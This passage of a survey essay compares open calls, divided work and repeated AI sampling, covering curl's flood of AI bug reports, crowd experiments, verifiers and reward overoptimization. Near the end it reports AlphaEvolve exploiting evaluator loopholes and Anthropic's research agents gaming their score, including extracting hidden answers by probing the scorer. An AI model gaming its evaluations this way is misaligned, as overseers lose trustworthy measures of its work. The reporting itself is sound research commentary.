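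Stenberg said in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* that people submitted AI output without checking it, which was quick for them but gave his team a couple of hours of work per report. cURL's bounties ranged from $500 to $10,000, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Even a 1% chance of the smallest bounty would be worth $5, probably more than it cost to ask a chatbot for a report.

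Stenberg tried several ways to discourage them. He asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* recounts that the project received seven reports in sixteen hours in January 2026. The project ended the bounty on 31 January, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

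HackerOne, the website that handled curl's reports, found that the number of reports sent to comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg didn't know why curl attracted so many more.

### Better reports and a longer queue

The number of reports dropped when the payments stopped, then rose higher than before. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but slop had almost disappeared and 15% to 16% of reports described genuine vulnerabilities.

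Ending the payments may have driven away people who only wanted money, but that probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Better AI tools are a more likely cause, since developers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Git and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

Even while the slop was at its worst, AI was helping people find real flaws in curl. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team sent what Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, called the first report that seemed to have used AI to identify a real vulnerability. The next month Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, which led to about 50 fixes. Unlike the slop senders, Rogers had chosen a good tool and stayed in contact with the team. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports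 that by May 2026 AI analysers had led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

Good reports still took time to review. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), his slides for a talk in October, Stenberg estimated that each issue took hours to days, and that better reports took longer. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that it would stop accepting reports for a month in July. The backlog he feared did not appear when reports resumed. Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in the first week, one of them genuine.

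The lull was short. By 9 October the project had a record 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, one of them rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week October 9, 2026*). During part of that month, about ten new reports arrived each day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week October 24, 2026*). At 1.5 to 12 person-hours each, a day's reports would take 15 to 120 person-hours.

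Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerability reports in public so that outsiders can help assess them and check the fixes. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that attackers can read these reports too. He had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but curl can't keep genuine vulnerabilities out of the public catalogue, because reporters can appeal and someone else will list them.

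A scan in November showed that it was still difficult to judge which bugs were vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran its OSS Scanner, an AI service that looks for flaws in open-source software, on curl's code and reported 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), curl's developers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner had therefore found a real fault in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure.

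AI tools can now often produce a *reproducer*, a short test that triggers the fault, so a reviewer can quickly confirm that the fault exists. It is harder to judge whether the fault could hurt anyone. Many of the recent reports depend on combinations of options that Stenberg thinks no real user would choose, and a reviewer needs to know how people use curl to judge that.

### Cheap entries and expensive reviews

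An open call saves the seeker the cost of failed attempts, but the seeker still has to pay for every review. If a share p of entries are genuine, each genuine one is worth V to the seeker, and each review costs c, then reading one more entry is worthwhile on average only if

p × V > c.

Suppose a genuine entry is worth 50 hours of the reviewers' time and each review takes five hours. If 15% of entries are genuine, the average review yields 7.5 hours of value, which is more than the time it takes. If only 5% are genuine, it yields 2.5 hours, and the seeker is better off not reading any more entries, even though this means missing some genuine ones. Plausible but worthless entries reduce the share that are genuine and also make reviews take longer, because a reviewer can't reject them at a glance.

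Convincing but worthless entries can crowd out good ones. Suppose a team can review 20 entries a week and receives 20, three of them good. It finds all three. If 40 convincing but worthless entries arrive as well, and the team picks 20 of the 60 at random to review, it will find only one good entry on average.

If the 40 extra entries are as good as the original 20, the team still finds three flaws, and reports of six more wait unread. This doesn't hurt a seeker who needs only one good answer, but it does hurt Curl, because an attacker with the same AI tools may find any of those six flaws before the team reads about them.

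A seeker can reduce the work of judging entries by requiring solvers to do more before they submit. InnoCentive did this when it required laboratory results. Curl runs about 200 automatic checks on proposed changes to its code, and in January Stenberg said nobody needed to look at a change until it had passed them. By October, AI-assisted changes had become so common, and some of them so poor, that the project also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

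People also suggested that curl charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was sound. TopCoder similarly took 25 points from anyone whose attack on a rival's code failed. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments are complicated and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. With the bounty in place, a $20 fee would have deterred someone with a 1% chance of winning $500 but not someone with a 15% chance. Now that curl pays nothing, even a sender nearly certain of being right would have no financial reason to risk the $20.

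## Direct comparisons of whole attempts and divided work

BP, the Alignment Research Center and curl each tried only one way of getting help, so nobody can tell whether splitting up their problems would have worked better. A few smaller experiments have compared whole attempts with divided work on the same or very similar tasks, using people or AI models. The results depend heavily on what the researchers kept equal, such as the number of workers, their pay, their hours or, for AI models, the amount of text they generated.

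### Working separately or improving the last attempt

In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to do three tasks in two ways. In the parallel version, each worker made a separate attempt. In the iterative version, each worker saw earlier workers' output and could build on it. The iterative version was shared work rather than strict task decomposition, because nobody assigned different parts of a task to different people.

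| Task | Workers per item | Iterative | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image (30 images) | 6 | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.4 out of 10 |
| Naming a company (6 companies), average name | 6 | 6.4 out of 10 | 6.2 out of 10 |
| Transcribing blurred text (12 passages) | 16 | 65% of words right | 62% of words right |

*Results from Little and colleagues. Other workers gave the ratings out of 10.*

In both versions, six writers earned 2 cents each for describing an image, and other workers received 25 cents in total for voting on which description was best, so judging cost twice as much as writing. The iterative descriptions scored higher (p = 0.04), apparently because they were longer, averaging 336 characters compared with 241. After the researchers adjusted for length, the two versions were equally good. Writers spent about three and a half minutes in both versions, so those who began with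 someone else's text used the time to add to it.

For company names, sharing raised the average rating but probably not the rating of the best name. Each worker suggested five names, and those who could see earlier suggestions tended to imitate them. For an online chat company, the first worker used "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two. Workers in the parallel version produced more varied names, including the top-rated one for four of the six companies. That is weak evidence by itself, because if the two methods were equally good, the parallel version would still produce the top-rated name for at least four of six companies about a third of the time.

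The ratings had a variance of 0.90 in the parallel version and 0.68 in the iterative one. If the ratings follow normal distributions, the best of 30 names would average 8.14 in the parallel version and 8.08 in the iterative one. For the best of a thousand names, the averages would be about 9.3 and 9.1. Variety matters more as the number of attempts grows, but the gain here looks small even with a thousand names.

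In the transcription task, workers earned 5 cents each to decipher text blurred almost beyond recognition. The iterative version did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.73), and some chains got stuck on early mistakes. One passage asked the reader not to touch anything in a house. Early workers read it as an invitation to ask for anything they needed, and later workers filled in the rest to match. After 16 workers, only 30% of the words were right, although several people working separately had deciphered the passage almost perfectly.

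Little and colleagues chose each word by taking the most common guess. If a perfect judge had instead picked the right guess whenever it appeared, accuracy would have been 76% with separate workers and 71% with the chains, though this difference could also be chance. The pay was equal, but separate workers spent longer on the task, 159 seconds compared with 130.

The researchers suggest starting several chains separately and then continuing the best one. Unlike TopCoder's programmers, who gained a great deal from sharing code, the transcribers had no automatic score they could use to check whether a borrowed idea was wrong.

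### A crowd and a team of three at the same jigsaw

In late October 2011 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $50,000 to the first team that could piece together five shredded documents and answer questions about them. The documents were in roughly 10,000 pieces, according to UC San Diego, whose researchers entered a team. Nearly 9,000 teams took part.

Reassembling a shredded page seems an ideal task to divide. Someone can join a few pieces without knowing what the rest of the page says, and anyone else can see whether they fit. The San Diego team put the pieces on a shared online board open to anyone, and promised key players a share of any winnings. CASW Showcase's *How A Lone Hacker Shredded the Myth of Crowdsourcing* reports that the team recruited more than 3,600 users, who corrected nearly 90% of one another's mistakes within minutes. The team finished three documents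 in four days and reached second place.

Then, for three nights, intruders scattered the pieces. One of the organisers recalls in Nautilus that thousands of person-hours disappeared in seconds. The team hadn't had time to set up identity checks or lock the finished sections, according to *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge*. Manuel Cebrian, who led the team, told Federal News Network that at least three or four people had attacked together, although CASW Showcase's headline attributes the attack to a lone hacker. Rivals could also log in and copy the crowd's progress. Cebrian's team planned a less open board, limited to invited top performers, and finished sixth.

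Three programmers from San Francisco won DARPA's shredder challenge. They had spent more than 600 hours developing software that helped them match the pieces, according to Nextgov's *DARPA names winner in shredder challenge* (2011).

This comparison was between unequal amounts of work. The crowd apparently lost more hours in one attack than the programmers had spent on their software. The crowd might also have lost without the sabotage, which UC San Diego calls only part of the reason for its loss.

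The attacks do show one advantage of separate attempts. A malicious contest entry leaves the other entries intact, but on the shared board a few people could destroy the work of thousands. *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* (Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues, 2014) later used the crowd's data to study the effects of honest errors and deliberate attacks. San Diego's players handled errors well, probably because a misplaced piece is easy to notice and move, but an attacker could scatter pieces much faster than the players could put them back.

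### Ten minutes per person

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, divided work much more strictly. It wanted to know whether people could solve a hard problem through small sub-tasks that made sense without knowledge of the whole. Its main software arranged sub-tasks in a tree. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes Relay, a simpler tool for exploring alternatives.

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report on the trials, which ran from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Each player had ten minutes to write notes and code, then passed both to a new player who hadn't seen any of the work, until somebody found the answer. The website checked answers automatically.

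The 103 volunteer programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, one player would solve 32 to 144 problems in 48 hours.

That comparison is unfair to the relay, because players spread themselves thinly across the problems and only 25 of the 40 had chains of more than five people. Ought also didn't properly test people working alone on the same problems, and its players had little practice at handing work over. Goldhaber and Evans therefore conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient.

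Much of the relay's inefficiency seems to have come from reading. One player remembers receiving ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten-minute turn to read the problem and what others had tried. Suppose a problem takes one person an hour. If each relay player spends seven minutes of a turn catching up, the relay needs 20 players and 200 minutes. If catching up takes nine minutes, it needs 60 players and ten hours, and if it takes all ten, adding players doesn't help.

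In the longest chain, 41 players worked for a total of nearly seven hours, and the code still had a one-line bug at the end. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program in ten minutes. Players made more progress when someone had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But someone first had to understand the whole problem well enough to set such a job, and the time limit rarely allowed that.

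### Workflows and changes of plan

Professionals can take on longer tasks when they have better tools for handing work over. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues proposed dividing design and engineering projects into linked tasks for paid online experts, with software managing the handoffs. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) later argued that fixed workflows fail on complex work because workers need to change the plan as they go.

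Student notes on the website 1Cademy, apparently about the same research, describe how this happens. If someone early in the sequence drops out, everyone after them has to wait for a replacement. An early worker may also make a design decision that doesn't suit a later task. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* adds that workers sometimes saw a better option but couldn't switch to it, whereas teams organised by role could talk and change course. Those teams had also divided the work, but they could change the division as they learned more. The notes give no figures for cost or quality and don't compare workflows with whole attempts.

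*Open Innovation and Organizational Boundaries* (Lakhani, Lifshitz-Assaf and Tushman, 2013) offers a framework for choosing between work inside a firm and work open to outsiders, based on how easily the task divides and how widely the knowledge it needs is spread. If the task is hard to divide and a few people have most of the knowledge, the firm should keep it inside. If the task divides easily and the knowledge is widespread, opening it up makes more sense. Under this framework, both conditions depend partly on the firm's strategy, because it can redesign a task to make it easier to divide or to reach more people who could help. The Harvard team did something similar when it rewrote its antibody problem for TopCoder's programmers.

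Like Nickerson and Zenger's theory of the firm, this framework is mainly about who should do the work, not whether to split it up. It seems to favour an open crowd for the Shredder Challenge, since the task divided easily and almost anyone could recognise a matching edge. But it does not account for handoffs or sabotage, which mattered a lot at Ought and San Diego.

### A million moves without an error

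AI models make it easier to repeat a task under different arrangements. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took division to an extreme by giving every move of a very long puzzle to a separate run of a language model.

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier researchers had found that models asked for the whole sequence of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

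The system, called MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. A run of the model receives a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. MAKER discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because such answers are more often wrong.
3. It requests more answers until one is k votes ahead of every other.
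4. It passes the winning position to the next run.

If each answer is right with chance p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins the vote with chance

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If p is 99.9%, the chance of getting through all the moves without an error is effectively zero with k = 1, about 35% with k = 2, and about 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and completed the puzzle without an error, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

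The researchers used the error rate per move to calculate how far a single run would get, rather than running whole attempts at the same cost as the divided work. For a model that writes out every move, the missing comparison hardly matters. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a complete attempt would succeed about once in 10^456 tries, so nobody could get a perfect solution by repeating whole attempts.

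However, a whole attempt that used code would be easy, since a short program can solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They were testing whether models could follow a known strategy for a very long time, and gave them no tools. If someone posted the same puzzle as a contest, the first competent programmer to see it would probably solve it.

The puzzle was also unusually easy to divide. The researchers supplied the strategy, the moves were all alike, and the next run needed only the position of the disks to continue. Ought's players, by contrast, had to work out what their predecessors were doing. MAKER also combined division with repeated sampling by having several runs attempt each move. A more general version, in which models proposed the divisions themselves, gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether most important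 problems can be divided this finely.

### One AI agent or several on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents across 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and models from three companies. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and limit on total computation, so each agent in a team could use less computation than an agent working alone.

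| Task | Arrangement | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Team with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web research | Agents exchanging messages directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

*Relative changes in score, from Kim and colleagues. An increase of 80.8% would raise a score of 30% to about 54%.*

The financial task divided easily into parts, while in the planning task each step limited the ones after it. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more tasks.

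Errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody reviewed the results, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

There is also a theoretical argument that a single agent that sees everything should do at least as well as a team on an equal budget. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) recounts Tran and Kiela's point that a summary passed between agents can't contain more information than the material it summarises. Tran and Kiela found that the single agent did do at least as well on questions that require linking several facts, when both had equal amounts of text for reasoning. But their argument assumes that an agent can use a long text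 as well as a short one, and many models can't.

Anchan and Sen tested the effect of longer text by asking a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to keep a running balance through ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. In one version, a single agent worked through the ledger in one growing conversation. In the divided version, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions, starting from a short note by the previous agent.

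| Transactions | Right final balance, single agent | Right final balance, divided | Tokens generated, single agent | Tokens generated, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

*Results on 100 ledgers of each length, from Anchan and Sen. Token figures are averages per ledger.*

The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when its conversation was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000.

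Both versions had the same budget for each transaction, but the divided version also had to write the notes. With 20 transactions, it generated twice as much text as the single agent, or about as much as two whole attempts would. If the two attempts' failures were independent, at least one would be right 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the divided version. Two whole attempts might therefore work better for someone who could recognise the correct balance, though the 74% would be lower if some ledgers are harder than others. With 100 transactions, the two versions generated about the same amount of text, and the divided one read only a tenth as much. No single agent got any of these ledgers right, so repeating whole attempts would probably not have helped.

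Their model also gives a rule for how often to hand over. If each handoff causes a loss h, each step adds k tokens to the conversation, and errors rise at a rate λ with every extra token, the best number of steps per agent is roughly

√( 2h / (λ × k) ).

A handoff that loses four times as much should therefore happen half as often. Their measurements gave 4.8 steps, close to the five they had already chosen, although their estimate of h was too uncertain to rule out zero. The model predicted that dividing the work would start to help at about 10 transactions, but they didn't test tasks with fewer than 20.

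Neither a fresh start nor specialisation requires a second agent. A single agent can clear its conversation and continue from a summary. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance while using far fewer tokens. The advantage fades when the library contains too many skills that are easy to confuse.

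Jwalapuram and colleagues came closest to comparing many whole attempts with divided work. For the whole attempts they used self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. On almost every task, self-consistency beat six automated systems that organise teams of agents, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Anchan and Sen also describe these results.

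The exception was a task about investors' transactions, set in long tables of prices, for which an expert had designed the division. Separate agents extracted and calculated the figures for each investor, and ordinary code coordinated them. GPT-5 scored 57.0 with self-consistency and 96.5 with the expert's division. The division cost $554.82, 16% more than the $478.40 for self-consistency, presumably without counting the expert's time. The automated systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the cost. A good division helped far more than extra attempts, but someone who understood the task had to design it. It also required a capable model. GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the same division, probably because it made too many mistakes even on the separate parts.

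## AI models as the many solvers

A language model writes its answer in small steps and usually picks each step partly at random, so it can give a hundred different answers to the same question. Researchers call each answer a *sample*. A seeker who collects many samples and keeps the best is running a best-of-many search with a single solver. This requires no prize or crowd, but the seeker now pays for every failed attempt.

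The seeker needs at least one correct sample and a way to recognise it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured these separately and found it much easier to improve the chance of getting a correct sample than the ability to recognise one.

### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. Drawing exactly k samples per problem would give a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

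1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only wrong answers. Coverage is the average of the result over all problems.

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is right twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of those sets contain only wrong answers, so the chance of at least one right answer in three is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. If the model got a second problem wrong all ten times, its coverage with three samples would average about 27% over the two problems.

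The counting formula is right on average. Putting the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 49%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

### Repeated sampling in 2024

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, kept improving as the number of samples per problem rose to a million. Brown and colleagues tested weaker models on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 samples per problem on four of them. On one set of contest problems, the share that the small model Gemma-2B solved at least once rose from 0.02% with one sample per problem to 7.1% with 10,000.

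The fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, contains real faults in software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one sample per fault and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. With five samples per fault, it fixed 29.6% for $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same software tools, fixed 26.7% in single attempts for $51.

If every fault had been equally hard, five samples would have fixed 58% of them and 250 practically all, but difficulty varied widely, as it did for AI agents in old Kaggle contests. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a curve of the form

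coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures for 1 and 250 samples has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. If it held further out, ten times as many samples would raise coverage from 56% to only about 70%.

Sampling also doesn't help when the model almost never gives the right answer. The eight Pythia models, which had little training on code, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 tries.

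More recent systems have much higher coverage. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) looks at Terminal-Bench V2, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Always picking the best attempt from all the systems on the benchmark's leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks.

### Picking out the right sample

Without a reliable verifier, much of that coverage is wasted. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried selecting the most common answer, or using a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the most that any of these methods improved accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%. On the hardest problems, the right answer may appear only a few times in 10,000 samples, so choosing the most common answer will miss it.

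A second language model can judge the solutions, but *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that ordinary judges often give competing solutions the same score. This happens partly because they output only their most likely score and discard the probabilities of the others.

Programmers usually check code with tests, which can pass a faulty program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when someone keeps sampling until a program passes. Suppose each sample is right with chance p, and the verifier passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

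chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

As with contest entries, collecting more samples doesn't raise this chance. If p is 20% and f is 10%, the chance stays at 71%, so a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will always do better.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same limit in practice. They ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a coding benchmark's original tests. Weaker models' programs failed more often, and some of these models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so a seeker might fix much of the problem by improving a few tests.

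They also accounted for the harm of accepting a faulty program. Suppose the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers. On an easy problem, where half the samples are right, a sample has a 50% chance of being right and accepted and a 2.5% chance of being wrong and accepted. On a hard problem, where only 1% are right, those chances are 1% and about 5%. If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, each extra attempt at the hard problem does more harm than good on average. Problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard, so it is better to give up early. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and was sometimes zero when faulty programs were very harmful.

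*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows how a verifier's errors limit the gain from repeated attempts, using 1,319 school arithmetic problems. With a perfect verifier and an average of three attempts per problem, a small Llama model solved 98% to 99%. With a verifier that passed 8% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of right ones, it solved 94.4% after an average of two attempts per problem, and raising the average to three brought no improvement.

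### When a higher score means a worse answer

Many tasks have no right answer to check against, so developers train a reward model on people's preferences and keep the sample it scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the limits of this method. They used one large "gold" reward model, in place of people, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, selected the best of n samples by proxy score, and scored the selected samples with the gold model.

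The proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose more slowly and could eventually fall. They fitted the gold score with the formula

gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d), where d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n ).

The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with ten samples and peaks at 1.00 with about 150. It then falls to 0.95 with a thousand and, if the formula still holds, to 0.38 with a million.

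Adding entries lowers the true quality of the winning answer when the very highest scores go mostly to answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge's errors followed a normal distribution, extra entries would still help a little.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of preference data to the calculation. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula relates performance to the amount of data and how hard the seeker optimises. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation, including for best-of-n selection. A seeker could use such a formula to decide whether to pay for more samples or for more human comparisons to train the judge.

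### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that avoids learned judges where it can. It works on problems whose answers a program can score:

1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
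3. The evaluator scores the new programs.
4. The best ones go back to step 2.

Since later programs build on earlier ones, this resembles TopCoder's open group more than a set of independent entries.

Google DeepMind tried its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report that it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2026 it had helped cut one kind of DNA-sequencing error by 30%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company account that lists only successes.

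Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report failures as well as successes on 67 problems. They usually asked AlphaEvolve to write programs that searched for an answer, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One call to the language model could then produce a program that made millions of attempts, each using far less compute than the call itself.

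AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes. In some problems a condition had to hold everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at selected points, so Georgiev and colleagues had to design evaluators that closed these gaps. They also found that a gradually changing score sometimes worked better than one that only counted successes.

Human advice made a large difference. In one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions once the researchers told it that a better size was possible, without explaining how to reach it. Experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, although *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Setup may have been easier for the mathematicians because their problems already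 had a clear quantity to improve.

The evolutionary procedure itself may deserve less of the credit. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares popular evolutionary systems with two simple methods, which matched or beat them in every area tested. For mathematical bounds, the choice of which programs to search through affected the results far more than the search method did. Noisy scoring also led to poor selections in the searches that designed software for AI agents, all of which produced designs that did worse than a simple majority vote.

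### Whether samples can replace distant specialists

A language model has read material from nearly every field, so in principle it could supply the cement chemist's method to someone with an oil problem. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a human crowd. The researchers ran an open contest for business ideas on reusing materials and cutting waste, and received 125 eligible entries. They also asked GPT-4 for solutions, sometimes telling it to answer as a particular kind of professional on a particular continent, or as a famous expert.

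In the comparison, 300 online evaluators who had passed a screening on the subject each rated 13 of the 234 solutions. Human solutions were more novel, both on average and among the most novel ideas. AI-assisted solutions scored higher on financial and environmental value and on overall quality. *Generative AI & Creative Problem Solving* (Boussioux, 2024) describes an earlier analysis in which each evaluator saw three human solutions and ten from GPT-4. Across 18 sets, that makes 54 human and 180 AI solutions, so the comparison included fewer than half of the human entries.

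GPT-4's solutions covered about as many industries as the crowd's but resembled one another much more, so playing different specialists did not make it as varied as different people. Its solutions did better when it produced them in sequence, with an instruction to make each one different from the last, than when they were sampled independently. Nobody built any of the businesses, however, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

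Newer models also tend to give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tests more than 70 of them on 100 open-ended requests and reports that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds the same tendency in 23 models across 13 languages.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how the first of these papers measured similarity. That paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, but any two answers to one request will share some vocabulary. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% counted as similar by the original standard. Ordinary same-request pairs counted as similar two to three times as often, so some real similarity may remain, but the critique does not settle whether it does. It also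 finds that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied.

None of this directly measures whether models fail on the same problems, which matters more to a seeker with a good verifier. Two models can describe a solution in similar words and still make different mistakes. The 98.9% figure for Terminal-Bench suggests that a large pool of systems has few failures in common, at least on tasks someone already knew how to solve.

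Mixing different solvers seems to help. Georgiev and colleagues found that a run using only expensive models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used cheaper models, perhaps because the cheaper ones suggested different approaches. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of people, Gemini 2.5 agents, or both tried to guess a hidden target from scores showing how close each guess was in meaning. Mixed groups did better than all-human or all-AI groups, and people made more unique guesses when AI agents were present.

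AI can also broaden a specialist's thinking. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on new product development, professionals who used AI produced more balanced solutions whatever their background. AI mainly improved the ideas they generated, while human judgement remained useful for choosing among them.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that used AI agents as a small research crowd. The agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a capable model using only a weaker model's judgements. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

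PGR = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best achievable score − weak teacher's score).

The best achievable score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The PGR is 0.75 if the teacher scores 60%, the trained model scores 75% and the best achievable score is 80%.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum, exchanged code, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

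Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The gap is very large, though the comparison favours the agents, which had far more working hours and could use the test scores to choose among their methods.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a second team of nine agents worked without separate starting directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly having the model train on its own predictions. That team still reached almost three times the human score. In earlier trials, giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps made them do worse, because it stopped them from running a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

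The agents also tried to game the score in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. On a mathematics task, one ignored the weak teacher after noticing that the most common answer was usually right. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some extracted hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, like the leaderboard attack that Blum and Hardt described. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found.

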